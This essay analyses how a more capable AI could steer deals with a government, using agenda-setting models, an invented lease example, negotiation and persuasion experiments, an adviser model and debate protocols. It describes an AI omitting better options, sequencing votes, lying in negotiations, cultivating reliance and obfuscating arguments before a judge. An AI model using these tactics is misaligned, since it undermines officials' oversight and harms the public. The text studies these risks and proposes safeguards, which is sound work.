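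The combined effect of many actions is harder to measure than the effect of each one. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. That is reassuring about individual actions, but the company could not reliably link them into sessions, so it could not see their combined effect. A ministry that audited once a year would have even less information.

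## How much power lies in choosing which options are offered?

Even if a ministry evaluated every concession correctly, it could still choose only between the lease and no lease. It might prefer a seven-year lease with continuous audits, but it can't choose one that nobody has proposed. The *agenda-setter* is the party that decides which proposals people choose between, and in what order. The *status quo* is whatever remains in force if people reject a proposal.

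### One offer, take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal worked out what an agenda-setter can get from a single offer in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how much freedom to act an AI has. The AI now has 20 and would like 100. The country would like 50, because some freedom helps the AI find cures. The country votes between the AI's proposal and staying at 20, and picks whichever is closer to 50. The AI therefore proposes 80, which is as far from 50 as 20 is, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. If the country had drafted the proposal, it would have chosen 50, and the AI would have accepted.

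If the status quo were 10, the AI could get 90, and if it were 0, the AI could get 100. The worse the present situation is for the country, the more the drafter can ask for. A disease, a war or a rival's progress therefore strengthens whoever drafts the remedy, even if the drafter did not cause the problem.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to spend as much as possible on replacing an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a bridge so expensive that every voter would prefer a cheaper one. Voters cannot choose a cheaper one because only the department can make proposals.

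This model has one vote, and both sides know exactly where the proposal lies on the scale. Lupia (1992) instead considers voters who know the status quo better than the proposal and are unsure what the agenda-setter wants. The country's position is closer to that of these voters. If officials accept a package because they expect it to leave the AI at 80, but the AI can foresee that the package will leave it at 95, the AI gets 95 on terms that the country would have accepted only for 80.

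### Three votes that leave everybody worse off

An agenda-setter can do even better when there are several voters and several votes. Suppose three groups, A, B and C, each hold 33 per cent of a country's computing, and an AI holds 1 per cent. The AI makes three proposals in a row, and each needs two groups' votes to pass.

| | A | B | C | AI | Who gains and votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33 | 33 | 33 | 1 | |
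| First proposal | 34 | 34 | 0 | 32 | A and B |
| Second proposal | 35 | 0 | 1 | 64 | A and C |
| Third proposal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 97 | B and C |

Each proposal gives two of the three groups one percentage point more than they had, so it passes. At the end the three groups together hold 3 per cent instead of 99, and all of them would rather go back to the start.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that agenda-setters can control the outcome of a wide range of votes. When a policy has at least two dimensions, such as spending on two programmes, majority preferences usually form a cycle: most voters prefer X to Y, most prefer Y to Z, and most prefer Z to X. An agenda-setter can then lead voters from any starting point to any outcome by choosing the order of the votes. McKelvey assumed that voters compare each proposal with the status quo and ignore what will come next, and that nobody else can propose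 an amendment.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that foresight doesn't save the groups from this trap if the agenda-setter can adapt each proposal to the result of the last vote. Suppose all three groups know exactly what the AI will propose in every situation. If they reject the first proposal, the AI will use its two remaining rounds to leave A, B and C with 35, 0 and 1. If they accept it, they will end up with 0, 1 and 2. B and C each do better by accepting, so both vote yes. The same comparison decides the other two votes, and A is outvoted all three times.

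The groups could agree to reject everything, but the AI could break that agreement in the last round by offering any two of them one point more.

Ali and colleagues prove that when people are dividing something up, the agenda-setter can get everything it wants within three rounds under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. Stricter majorities only slow it down, and ten rounds would be enough even if nine countries out of ten had to agree.

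A unanimity rule would stop the sequence, because C would veto the first proposal. But it would also let a single group block a proposal that benefits everyone until that group got a larger share. A single decision-maker with consistent preferences is safe from the sequence too, but not from the single offer of 80.

Allowing anyone to make proposals would also change the result. After the third vote, any group could propose going back to the start and win all three groups' votes.

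### Bundles and deadlines

An agenda-setter can gain power by adding issues. If a vote concerns only one issue, such as how many chips the AI may use, the voter in the middle limits what the agenda-setter can get. With three or more issues, Ali and colleagues find that an agenda-setter with enough rounds of voting almost always gets what it wants or something very close to it. This holds even if the voters largely agree with one another and the agenda-setter wants something very different. The agenda-setter can therefore benefit from adding a third issue that is already settled in its favour.

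The lease covers the building, the budget, network access and audits. Officials have good reason to assess the value of these terms together, because they are worth more to the AI in combination. But if parliament also votes on them together, the drafter has more room to trade one group's losses for another's gains. Parliament could assess the whole package and still vote on each clause separately.

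Deadlines also help the agenda-setter. According to earlier work that Ali and colleagues discuss, an agenda-setter's power is severely limited when voters can reconsider a decision forever. A fixed end date restores that power, so an agenda-setter has a reason to invent one. An AI offering a cure would hardly need to invent a deadline, because patients are dying and a rival country might sign first.

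Real parliaments rarely give one party the sole right to make proposals, and their members don't know each other's preferences exactly. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) says that predicting an agenda-setter's power requires specifying both sides' preferences, the rules, whether voters look ahead, and what each side knows. The rules are probably the easiest of these for people to change.

### How much does presentation matter?

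The drafter also decides how to describe the options. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they said the safe programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When they said that 400 would die under it, 22 per cent did. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 36 samples and reported in 2014 that the effect held but was about half as large.

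*Defaults*, which take effect if people do nothing, are probably more powerful. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019) and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. If half of people would otherwise choose an option, an effect of that size would raise the share to about three-quarters. But the results varied widely, and some defaults had no effect. In a deal with an AI, automatic renewal is a default, and so is a clause that lets the AI go ahead unless an official objects within thirty days.

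The evidence for *decoys* is much weaker. A decoy is an option the drafter includes only to make another look better, such as an obviously worse lease next to the real one. In 2014, Yang and Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce this effect, and only 11 clearly worked.

Published figures for such techniques also tend to be too high. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos found that "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in academic papers. In 126 trials by two American organizations that run nudges for governments, the average was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the difference to journals' preference for successful experiments.

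Government lawyers would probably be harder to influence, but these figures are averages. If an AI could predict how a particular minister would react, it could use a decoy only when it was likely to work.

### Leaving out the best option

An AI can also influence a decision by leaving out options. In the table below, the country accurately estimates what each package is worth to it, and everything the AI says is true.

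| Package | Worth to the country | Worth to the AI | Does the AI show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| Two-year lease, continuous audits | 70 | 20 | No |
| Five-year lease, continuous audits | 55 | 45 | No |
| Ten-year lease, yearly audits | 30 | 80 | Yes |
| Fifteen-year lease, yearly audits | 15 | 90 | Yes |

The ministry turns down the fifteen-year lease and signs the ten-year one. It is better off than it would be with no deal, and its officials will remember having had a choice. But the AI would have accepted either of two other packages that they never saw, and either would have been much better for the country.

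de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, call this "selection-by-negation". It is one form of what they call *selection power*, the capacity to influence outcomes by shaping the pool of possible options, controlling which of them people see, and framing those. They write *Y* for all the options that the rules allow and *S* for the ones the AI shows. Every option in *S* can pass every check, and the AI can still steer the result by what it leaves out of *S*. A regulator who inspects only the options on the table would find nothing wrong.

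Human negotiators leave options out too, but they can't search as widely. If a deal has ten clauses and each could take five forms, there are almost 10 million possible packages. A team of officials might compare twenty. A sufficiently capable AI could estimate what every package was worth to each side, then offer only those that served it best among the ones people would accept.

Predicting people's reactions helps an AI that drafts the offer, even if it makes only one. Suppose the status quo is 20 and the AI knows only that the country's ideal is either 45 or 55, with equal probability. The country would accept up to 70 in the first case and up to 90 in the second. An offer of 90 would fail half the time and leave the AI with 55 on average, so it does better by offering 70, which the country would accept in either case. If the AI could tell which case it faced, it would get 80 on average,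 a gain of 10 from prediction alone, without any persuasion or haggling.

In the lease example, the AI takes nothing from the country and gives it a new option. But Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, counts creating options as a kind of power, alongside removing or obstructing them. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that having many options doesn't guarantee a meaningful choice. People can feel that they are making a major decision for themselves when an AI system has already shaped which futures look realistic or desirable to them.

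Ji's argument is philosophical and mostly concerns individuals. In one example, a student chooses computer science because AI has made the degree look valuable, while AI is also changing the jobs the degree leads to. A country considering the lease would be in a similar position, because the AI that describes its future under the deal would also help bring about that future.

### Can a prediction narrow the choice?

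An AI might honestly tell a minister that it expects parliament to approve the lease eventually. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) suggests that some people would then give less thought to refusing. It reports four studies with 1,305 people, based on a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's paradox.

Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that the second box held $3 if the AI had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents could no longer change, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second.

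In the first study, 41 per cent of the 100 people who believed an AI had made the prediction left the dollar behind. Among another 100, who believed a random wheel had set the contents, 26 per cent did. In the second study, which had 601 participants, the shares were 42 to 45 per cent with the AI and about 15 per cent without it. Across both studies, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of leaving the dollar by 3.39. This reduced average earnings by 10.7 per cent if the second box was full and 42.9 per cent if it was empty.

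No AI had predicted anything. In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds, and for about half of them the second box was empty every time. In the last round, 30.6 per cent of that group still took only the empty box.

An AI's prediction may carry no special authority. In the third study, 303 people considered imaginary situations. In one, a company had already decided whether to hire them, based on a prediction of what they would do, and they had to choose whether to go to another interview. Across all the situations, people gave up the extra opportunity in 26.7 per cent of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6 per cent when a human expert had, and 10.6 per cent when there was no prediction.

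Leaving the dollar isn't necessarily a mistake. Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's paradox, and someone who thinks the AI predicts well has a reason to take only the second box. But these participants had no evidence that the AI predicted well. The sums were also small, and the AI did not write the options, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about how a minister would react.

### What could people do about it?

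The most direct remedy in Romer and Rosenthal's model is a better status quo. If the country improved its position from 20 to 35, for example by funding its own research into Alzheimer's disease, the most the AI could get would fall from 80 to 65. This would work even if the country didn't know which options the AI had left out. But research takes years, and the country's position could worsen again once it relied on the AI's drug.

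Romer and Rosenthal also warn about laws that end a public programme unless legislators renew it. These laws can strengthen the agency that drafts the renewal, because legislators who reject its draft are left with no programme. The lease could have the same problem if it contained a *sunset clause*, which would end it on a set date unless people renewed it. If the drug supply also ended on that date, the AI could ask for a great deal in return for a renewal. The country would therefore need another way to make the drug before then.

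A rival drafter could bring the AI's offer down. If the AI proposes 80 and someone else can propose 79, the AI has to answer with 78, and so on until one of them proposes 50. Romer and Rosenthal leave open how much of an agenda-setter's power would survive competition in practice. Most of it might survive if the rivals were AIs that all wanted 100 and could coordinate, or if only one of them could supply the cure. Human advisers can't search 10 million packages, but they only need to find one better than the AI's.

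A right to amend would let the ministry propose the five-year lease. The AI could still refuse, although it would gain by accepting, given the values in the table. It also matters who makes the last proposal. Ali and colleagues cite a model by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo in which several parties take turns proposing and the last to propose effectively dictates the outcome. A right to amend earlier drafts may therefore not protect people if the AI writes the final one.

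Requiring an AI to list the options it rejected addresses omission, but the AI could comply by listing millions of packages, too many for officials to find the best one. Officials could instead ask which package, of all those the AI would accept, is best for the country. An honest AI couldn't name the wrong one, but it might decline to answer, and the question still wouldn't cover consequences the officials hadn't thought of. Ji recommends keeping lasting records of the assumptions behind an AI's recommendations, which would at least let later officials check what their predecessors had missed.

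De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz propose that the AI not choose which options are offered. In their design, a separate program with no goals of its own generates the options, and the AI only scores them and gives arguments for and against each. Another program then selects from them, partly by lottery, and people see the results in random order.

They had the AI try to manipulate the selection in five ways on simulated financial tasks, without human decision-makers. Even with every safeguard on, 45 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Across all versions of the system, attempts to influence the order of the options never worked, one-sided arguments worked 30 per cent of the time, and exaggerated scores worked 83 per cent of the time. Switching off the check on how options were presented raised the overall success rate only to 48 per cent, so that check seems to have added little.

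The tests did not cover what happens when the AI leaves options out, because in this design it can't remove any. That protection depends on how well the program generates the options. In the tests, the program drew on a ready-made pool, but nobody has a complete list of ways to exchange a data centre for a cure, so it could miss the two-year lease without anyone trying to hide it.

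## What have experiments with AI negotiators shown?

Arguments about how people could lose from a deal with a more capable AI come mostly from economic models and from experiments in which people bargained with each other. Researchers have also had AI systems bargain, usually with each other and sometimes with people. None of these experiments involves a long-term deal like a ten-year lease, but several test whether a more capable negotiator gets better terms, and a few test whether the other side notices.

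### A market run by AI agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested both with real goods. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees, gave each $100 to spend, and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to sell or might buy, and at what price. An AI agent then traded for each person on the office messaging system. The agents advertised, haggled in ordinary English and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

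Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once and didn't tell the employees how they differed. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead.

People with an Opus agent made 2.07 more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic notes that the average price differences could overstate Opus's skill at haggling if it was also better at finding good opportunities. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

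The employees showed little sign of noticing this. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and gave an average of 4.05 to deals by Opus and 4.06 to deals by Haiku. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the results of their Opus market higher and 11 ranked those of their Haiku market higher. That split could easily be chance. But with so few people, it is also compatible with as many as three-quarters of people preferring what the better agent got them, so it doesn't show that people can't tell the difference.

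It is striking that so many of these employees missed the difference, since they could compare the results of all four markets, while a country that signs a lease sees only one outcome. But the differences were small, and someone who gets $10 for an old lamp instead of $13 may not care enough to notice. The participants were also volunteers who work for an AI company, and they knew roughly what their belongings were worth to them. The experiment shows that people can overlook a small disadvantage even when they have everything they need to see it, but it can't show how they would judge a disadvantage that has not yet appeared.

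A negotiator can also claim much of the value in a deal and still leave the other side satisfied. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and the agents held about 120,000 negotiations. The best all-round agent prepared at length before it made an offer. It did better than 93 per cent of agents at claiming value for itself, and better than 97 per cent on how highly its opponents rated the experience. Its opponents may have been right to be pleased, because it was also among the best at finding terms that benefited both sides. But nobody could have judged from their ratings alone how much value it had kept for itself.

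More capable agents don't always get the larger share. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases, and the strongest never did. But the strongest model from Alibaba's Qwen family kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to models from other companies. Of the factors Liang and Xu varied, the patience they assigned to each side in the instructions explained 90 per cent of the variation in how the two sides split the gains. An AI in no hurry could therefore have an advantage over a ministry whose patients are dying, even if the AI were no more capable.

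### Do people still bargain better than AI?

Several studies found that language models were poor negotiators. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared how people and four small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini) bargained over a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled halfway, at $230,000. When GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini played both sides, they typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole $10,000 gain. Some of the model sellers revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions.

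The models also made little use of leverage. Shah and colleagues varied which side had the better alternative and which was under time pressure, and GPT-4.1-nano agreed on $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer was in the stronger position. They conclude that better models don't negotiate better. But all four models were small, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player knew what the chips were worth to them but not what most colours were worth to the others. Groups of GPT-4o agents and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents then played the same games. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of the possible gains and GPT-4o achieved 62 per cent. Across all versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro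 achieved 42 to 45 per cent, less than people did. The models tended to offer more chips than they asked for, which worked because the other players were copies of the same model. People never played against the models, so the experiment does not show how much people could have gained from these offers.

Newer models have done better against people who know how to negotiate. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students finishing a negotiation course bargained with GPT-5. In a negotiation over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the gains on average. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students, who had just had extra training for it, took 53.8 per cent, which was not significantly more than half.

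Zhu and colleagues also measured how much of the maximum joint gain pairs of negotiators achieved in another job negotiation. Pairs of students achieved 87 per cent and pairs of GPT-5 agents 96 per cent. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents, the model that got the better prices in Project Deal, achieved only 80 per cent, significantly less than the students. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse. With extra software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round, no model did significantly worse than the students. Whether newer models still bargain worse than people therefore depends on the model, the task and the software around it. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the weaknesses may already be smaller.

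Some of the models' success came from lying, which the AI in the cure example doesn't do. Another AI judged the transcripts and estimated lying rates of about 34 per cent for GPT-5.2, 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 11 per cent for Grok 4. Models that lied more than their opponents took slightly larger shares. Requiring honesty would therefore remove some of the advantage, but probably not much, because a typical difference in lying was associated with a difference of only about two percentage points in share.

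### Does an AI use what it knows?

Unequal foresight harms people only if the AI can use what it foresees to get better terms for itself. Current models often fail to do this. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side wanted. These agents represented those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. They often made the concessions that got them less in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers.

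*TERMS-Bench* (2026) reports something similar for 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Every model gained less when the other side's messages contained useful clues about its position. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much. Grok 4.20 was the best at working out what kind of opponent it faced, but its gains were only average.

These results count against the worry for now. One of these models might understand a government's position perfectly and still give away too much in a deal with it. But the weakness doesn't look fundamental. In the chip game, Qian and colleagues also tested a simple program that used each acceptance and refusal to narrow down what the chips were worth to the others, then made the offer with the highest expected profit for itself. Groups of these programs achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the possible gains, more than people or either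 language model. The program worked only in that game, but it shows that a negotiator can profit from inferences that language models already make.

### Can an AI talk people into an agreement?

An AI that bargains badly could still persuade people that its first offer is a good one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experts competed with the AI to persuade ordinary participants in online surveys.

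In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
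| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI to practise on | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. The best persuaders in every group except the random members of the public could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

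The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half to reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A ministry could apply this by accepting only short written submissions and taking its time over each. Participants also couldn't tell true claims from false ones, and both kinds persuaded them about equally well.

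Among people who answered again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. This fading matters a great deal in an election campaign but less for a contract, where persuasion has to last only until somebody signs. A cooling-off period of several months might therefore protect people better than a second meeting the next day.

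Hackenburg and colleagues warn that other persuaders, such as politicians or experienced negotiators, might do better than those they tested, and that people might respond differently when more than a pound is at stake. Officials could also consult colleagues, and a minister who already opposed the lease would probably be harder to persuade than a volunteer in a paid survey.

### The missing experiment

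In all of these bargaining experiments, the negotiators divide a gain whose value to them is fixed from the start, and they usually finish within minutes. None measures whether people accept terms with drawbacks that appear years later. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) find mixed evidence on whether people bargain with an AI as they do with each other, and list the effects of repeated encounters as an open question.

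The chip game comes closest to a deal whose long-run costs people cannot evaluate. One player gained $1.80 by swapping nine red chips for nine blue ones. On the next turn, someone offered a ten-for-ten swap that would have been worth $2.00, but the player no longer had enough red chips. GPT-4o agents often committed too early in this way. But the player missed out on only 20 cents, the better offer came just one turn later, and the player who proposed the first swap could not have foreseen it.

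In a better test, only the AI would know about a delayed cost. Suppose a person plays 20 rounds and starts with ten tokens of different shapes. In each of the first ten rounds, an AI offers 40 cents for a token of its choice. Five are harmless to sell. Each of the other five, if sold, reduces the player's income by 10 cents a round from round 11 onwards, or $1 in total. The AI knows which are which and gains 50 cents from a harmless token and $1.50 from a costly one. It may refuse to answer a question but may not lie.

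Both sides benefit from trading the harmless tokens, so refusing every deal is not the best strategy. A player who sells only the harmless tokens gains $2, one who sells all ten tokens loses $1, and one who sells only the costly ones loses $3. At the end of round ten, however, every player who has sold anything has more money than at the start and no visible loss. Researchers would ask players to rate the fairness of the deals then and again after round 20. The difference between the two ratings would measure how much of the disadvantage players had failed to notice.

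Changing one thing at a time would show what causes the losses. If a computer with no information about the costs asked for tokens at random, players would still make mistakes, but the requests wouldn't target the tokens that hurt them most. If the costs appeared immediately after each sale, players could learn from the first bad one. If players read a warning in the rules that some tokens might matter later, they would be unsure about the cost instead of unaware of it. In another version, players could buy tokens back at a price set by the AI, which would show whether they try to reverse the deal while they still can.

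The warning creates a practical difficulty because researchers normally have to explain an experiment to its participants. Telling them that the rules are incomplete would make them suspect a hidden cost. Researchers could ask for consent in general terms, then explain the hidden cost afterwards and repay any losses, though an ethics committee might not approve this.

If players lost nothing to a current language model, the model might have failed to use its knowledge, as the agents in Cosentino and colleagues' experiments did. Some players should therefore face a simple program that always requests the costly tokens first. If they did well against that program too, that would be some evidence that people are cautious enough. An hour-long game for a few dollars would still be a poor substitute for a decade-long deal, so researchers could spread the rounds over several months so that players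 get used to the extra money before the costs begin.

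## Can advisers and rival AIs supply the missing foresight?

A country doesn't have to foresee the effects of a lease itself if it can get a forecast it has good reason to believe. Patients who can't judge an operation ask another surgeon, and firms hire accountants when they buy other firms. A ministry could ask a second AI for advice, have two AIs argue about the lease in front of officials, or invite several AIs to make competing offers. If any of these worked well enough, unequal foresight would matter much less.

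### What would a trusted adviser need?

An adviser has to see the consequence that matters and want to mention it, and the ministry may struggle to find one that does both. An older, simpler AI that people have studied for years is less likely to have hidden aims, but it may miss what the newer AI foresees. An adviser as capable as the newer AI would see more, but its motives would be as hard for people to check as the lease.

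The adviser may not need to be quite as capable as the AI offering the deal. If a grandmaster offers a beginner a free rook, the beginner can get good advice from a modest chess program, because checking a move is easier than finding the best one. But the program can check the offer by playing out the next twelve moves, and nobody can play out the next twenty years of a deal that way.

AI systems now have a good record on short-term questions, and by summer 2026 the best bots nearly matched professional forecasters on Metaculus. Its tournaments are seasonal, so they mostly score forecasts that can be checked within months. An adviser that made its first twenty-year forecast in 2026 could not be scored on it until 2046, ten years after the lease had run out.

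Errors can also build up over a longer period. If each year's events depend on those of the year before, and the adviser has a 95 per cent chance of getting each year right, it has a 36 per cent chance of getting all twenty years right. Some long-run forecasts are easier. The number of sixty-year-olds in 2046 is fairly predictable because all of them are already alive. The effect of the lease is harder to forecast, and even in 2046 nobody will know how the country would have fared without it.

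A forecasting record is evidence of ability but not of loyalty. An adviser with its own aims could forecast honestly when people would soon learn the answer, slant its forecasts only when they wouldn't, and still get excellent scores in forecasting tournaments. Researchers could test ability over longer periods by training a model only on texts from before 2000 and asking it about 2020. This would be useful, but it wouldn't test loyalty, or the ability to forecast the results of a deal with a more capable AI, since no such deal was made before 2020.

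### Advice that people stop questioning

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows mathematically how an AI that only advises officials could gain control, even though they can always ignore its advice. For example, someone might find that an assistant's driving directions are usually right and stop checking them. After a year of following every turn, they couldn't find the way alone.

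In the model, influence is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. If influence is ε now, it is (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε) in the next round, where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. Its reward is the person's approval, and people who already rely on it question it less and rate it higher.

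In Oberman's numerical example, reliance doesn't fade, and a message that builds it lowers the adviser's approval by 10 points. The first such message raises influence by one percentage point, which adds 1 point of approval in every later round. The adviser values each round at 95 per cent of the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the extra approval is worth at most 9.7 points, so the adviser answers without building reliance. In a session of 16 rounds, it is worth 10.2, so the adviser starts to build reliance. If the relationship has no set end, the adviser builds reliance for 64 rounds under the same formulas, after which the person follows the advice about 47 per cent of the time.

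A safety check at launch would not catch this, because influence is still low then and every later message could pass the same check. Oberman finds that a fixed limit on influence also limits the damage to a person's ability to get what they want. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to make people rely on it. Neither measure undoes decisions that people have already made on its advice. A ministry under such a limit might have to decide some cases without advice. Wiping the memory would be awkward, because an adviser on a ten-year lease needs to remember earlier years.

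The model is a warning about incentives, but it is not evidence that advisers behave this way. In the model, people either follow the advice or do what they would have done anyway, whereas a good official might use the advice to form a different plan. An adviser whose training rewarded accuracy instead of approval would also lack this particular incentive.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI to rate whether each conversation could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over personal decisions. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048 per cent, there were signs that someone had adopted distorted beliefs. In another 0.018 per cent, people had acted against their own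 values, for example by sending a message the AI had written and regretting it.

The rates varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. A lease raises technical questions, but it also involves value judgments, such as how much control is worth giving up for a cure.

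Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to interactions with a moderate or severe potential for these problems, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They gave one less often than average when they had acted against their values. A ministry therefore can't rely on its officials' satisfaction to judge whether an adviser is misleading them.

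The rated interactions showed more of these problems in late 2025 than a year earlier, though this may reflect a change in who was giving ratings. The results fit Oberman's assumption that reliance raises approval, but they don't test it, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately and could not follow one person's reliance over time. They also probably missed many cases in which people regretted the advice but never came back to say so.

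### Two AIs argue before a judge

An adviser might leave something out, and officials might not notice. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, which gives a second AI a reason to point out what the first one has missed. A debate about the lease could go like this:

1. Alice, an AI, claims that the country will be able to manage without its AI tenant when the lease ends. Bob, another AI, disputes it.
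2. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones: another firm could make the drug, the electricity grid could do without the tenant's business, and auditors could still follow the tenant's accounts.
3. Bob picks the claim he thinks is false, say the one about the grid.
4. Alice defends it with still smaller claims, and Bob picks again, until they reach one that an official can check, such as whether clause 14 lets the tenant buy power stations.
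5. The official reads clause 14 and names the winner. In training, one side's gain is the other's loss.

This could help with unawareness, which just asking an AI questions does not solve. The official doesn't need to think of the grid, because Bob can win by bringing it up.

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who can only make quick checks can use a debate between perfect debaters to get the right answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge also needs to read very little. For a calculation with a million steps, Alice writes out the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing and three of the values involved, which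 takes about 23 bits (yes-or-no symbols). A billion steps would take about 33 bits.

The proof assumes debaters with unlimited ability and a question with a definite answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should focus on what can be learned. This is a serious difficulty for the lease, because neither debater could have learned from a finished deal of the same kind.

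### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate can also fail because a dishonest debater makes an argument too tangled for anyone to resolve. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but not what its factors are. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob can't work out which, so he will almost certainly challenge the wrong one and lose.

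In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have Bob estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to choose an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If Alice makes 1,000 claims, one of them false, Bob can give each a 0.1 per cent chance of being false. Alice can't find the false one either, so she will probably pick a true claim, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points, and earn almost nothing.

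The protocol protects the judge even when nobody can find the flaw. Bob needs more computing than Alice, but not vastly more if she makes only a few claims at each stage. An honest Alice can win only if she knows the answers to her smaller claims and her conclusion would not change much if a few of the estimates were slightly wrong. The 2025 paper gives the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Even if a tenth of all the studies were worthless, most of the evidence would still favour the drug. An earlier version of the main theorem defined this stability incorrectly, and the authors corrected the error.

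The cure could pass this test more easily than the lease. "No clause will cost the country control" is false if any part of it is false. If it depends on 1,000 independent claims, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 37 per cent. Unless Alice could find a stronger argument, the protocol would reject her claim even if the lease were safe. It is sensible to err towards rejection, but a ministry that followed every such verdict would turn down many good deals.

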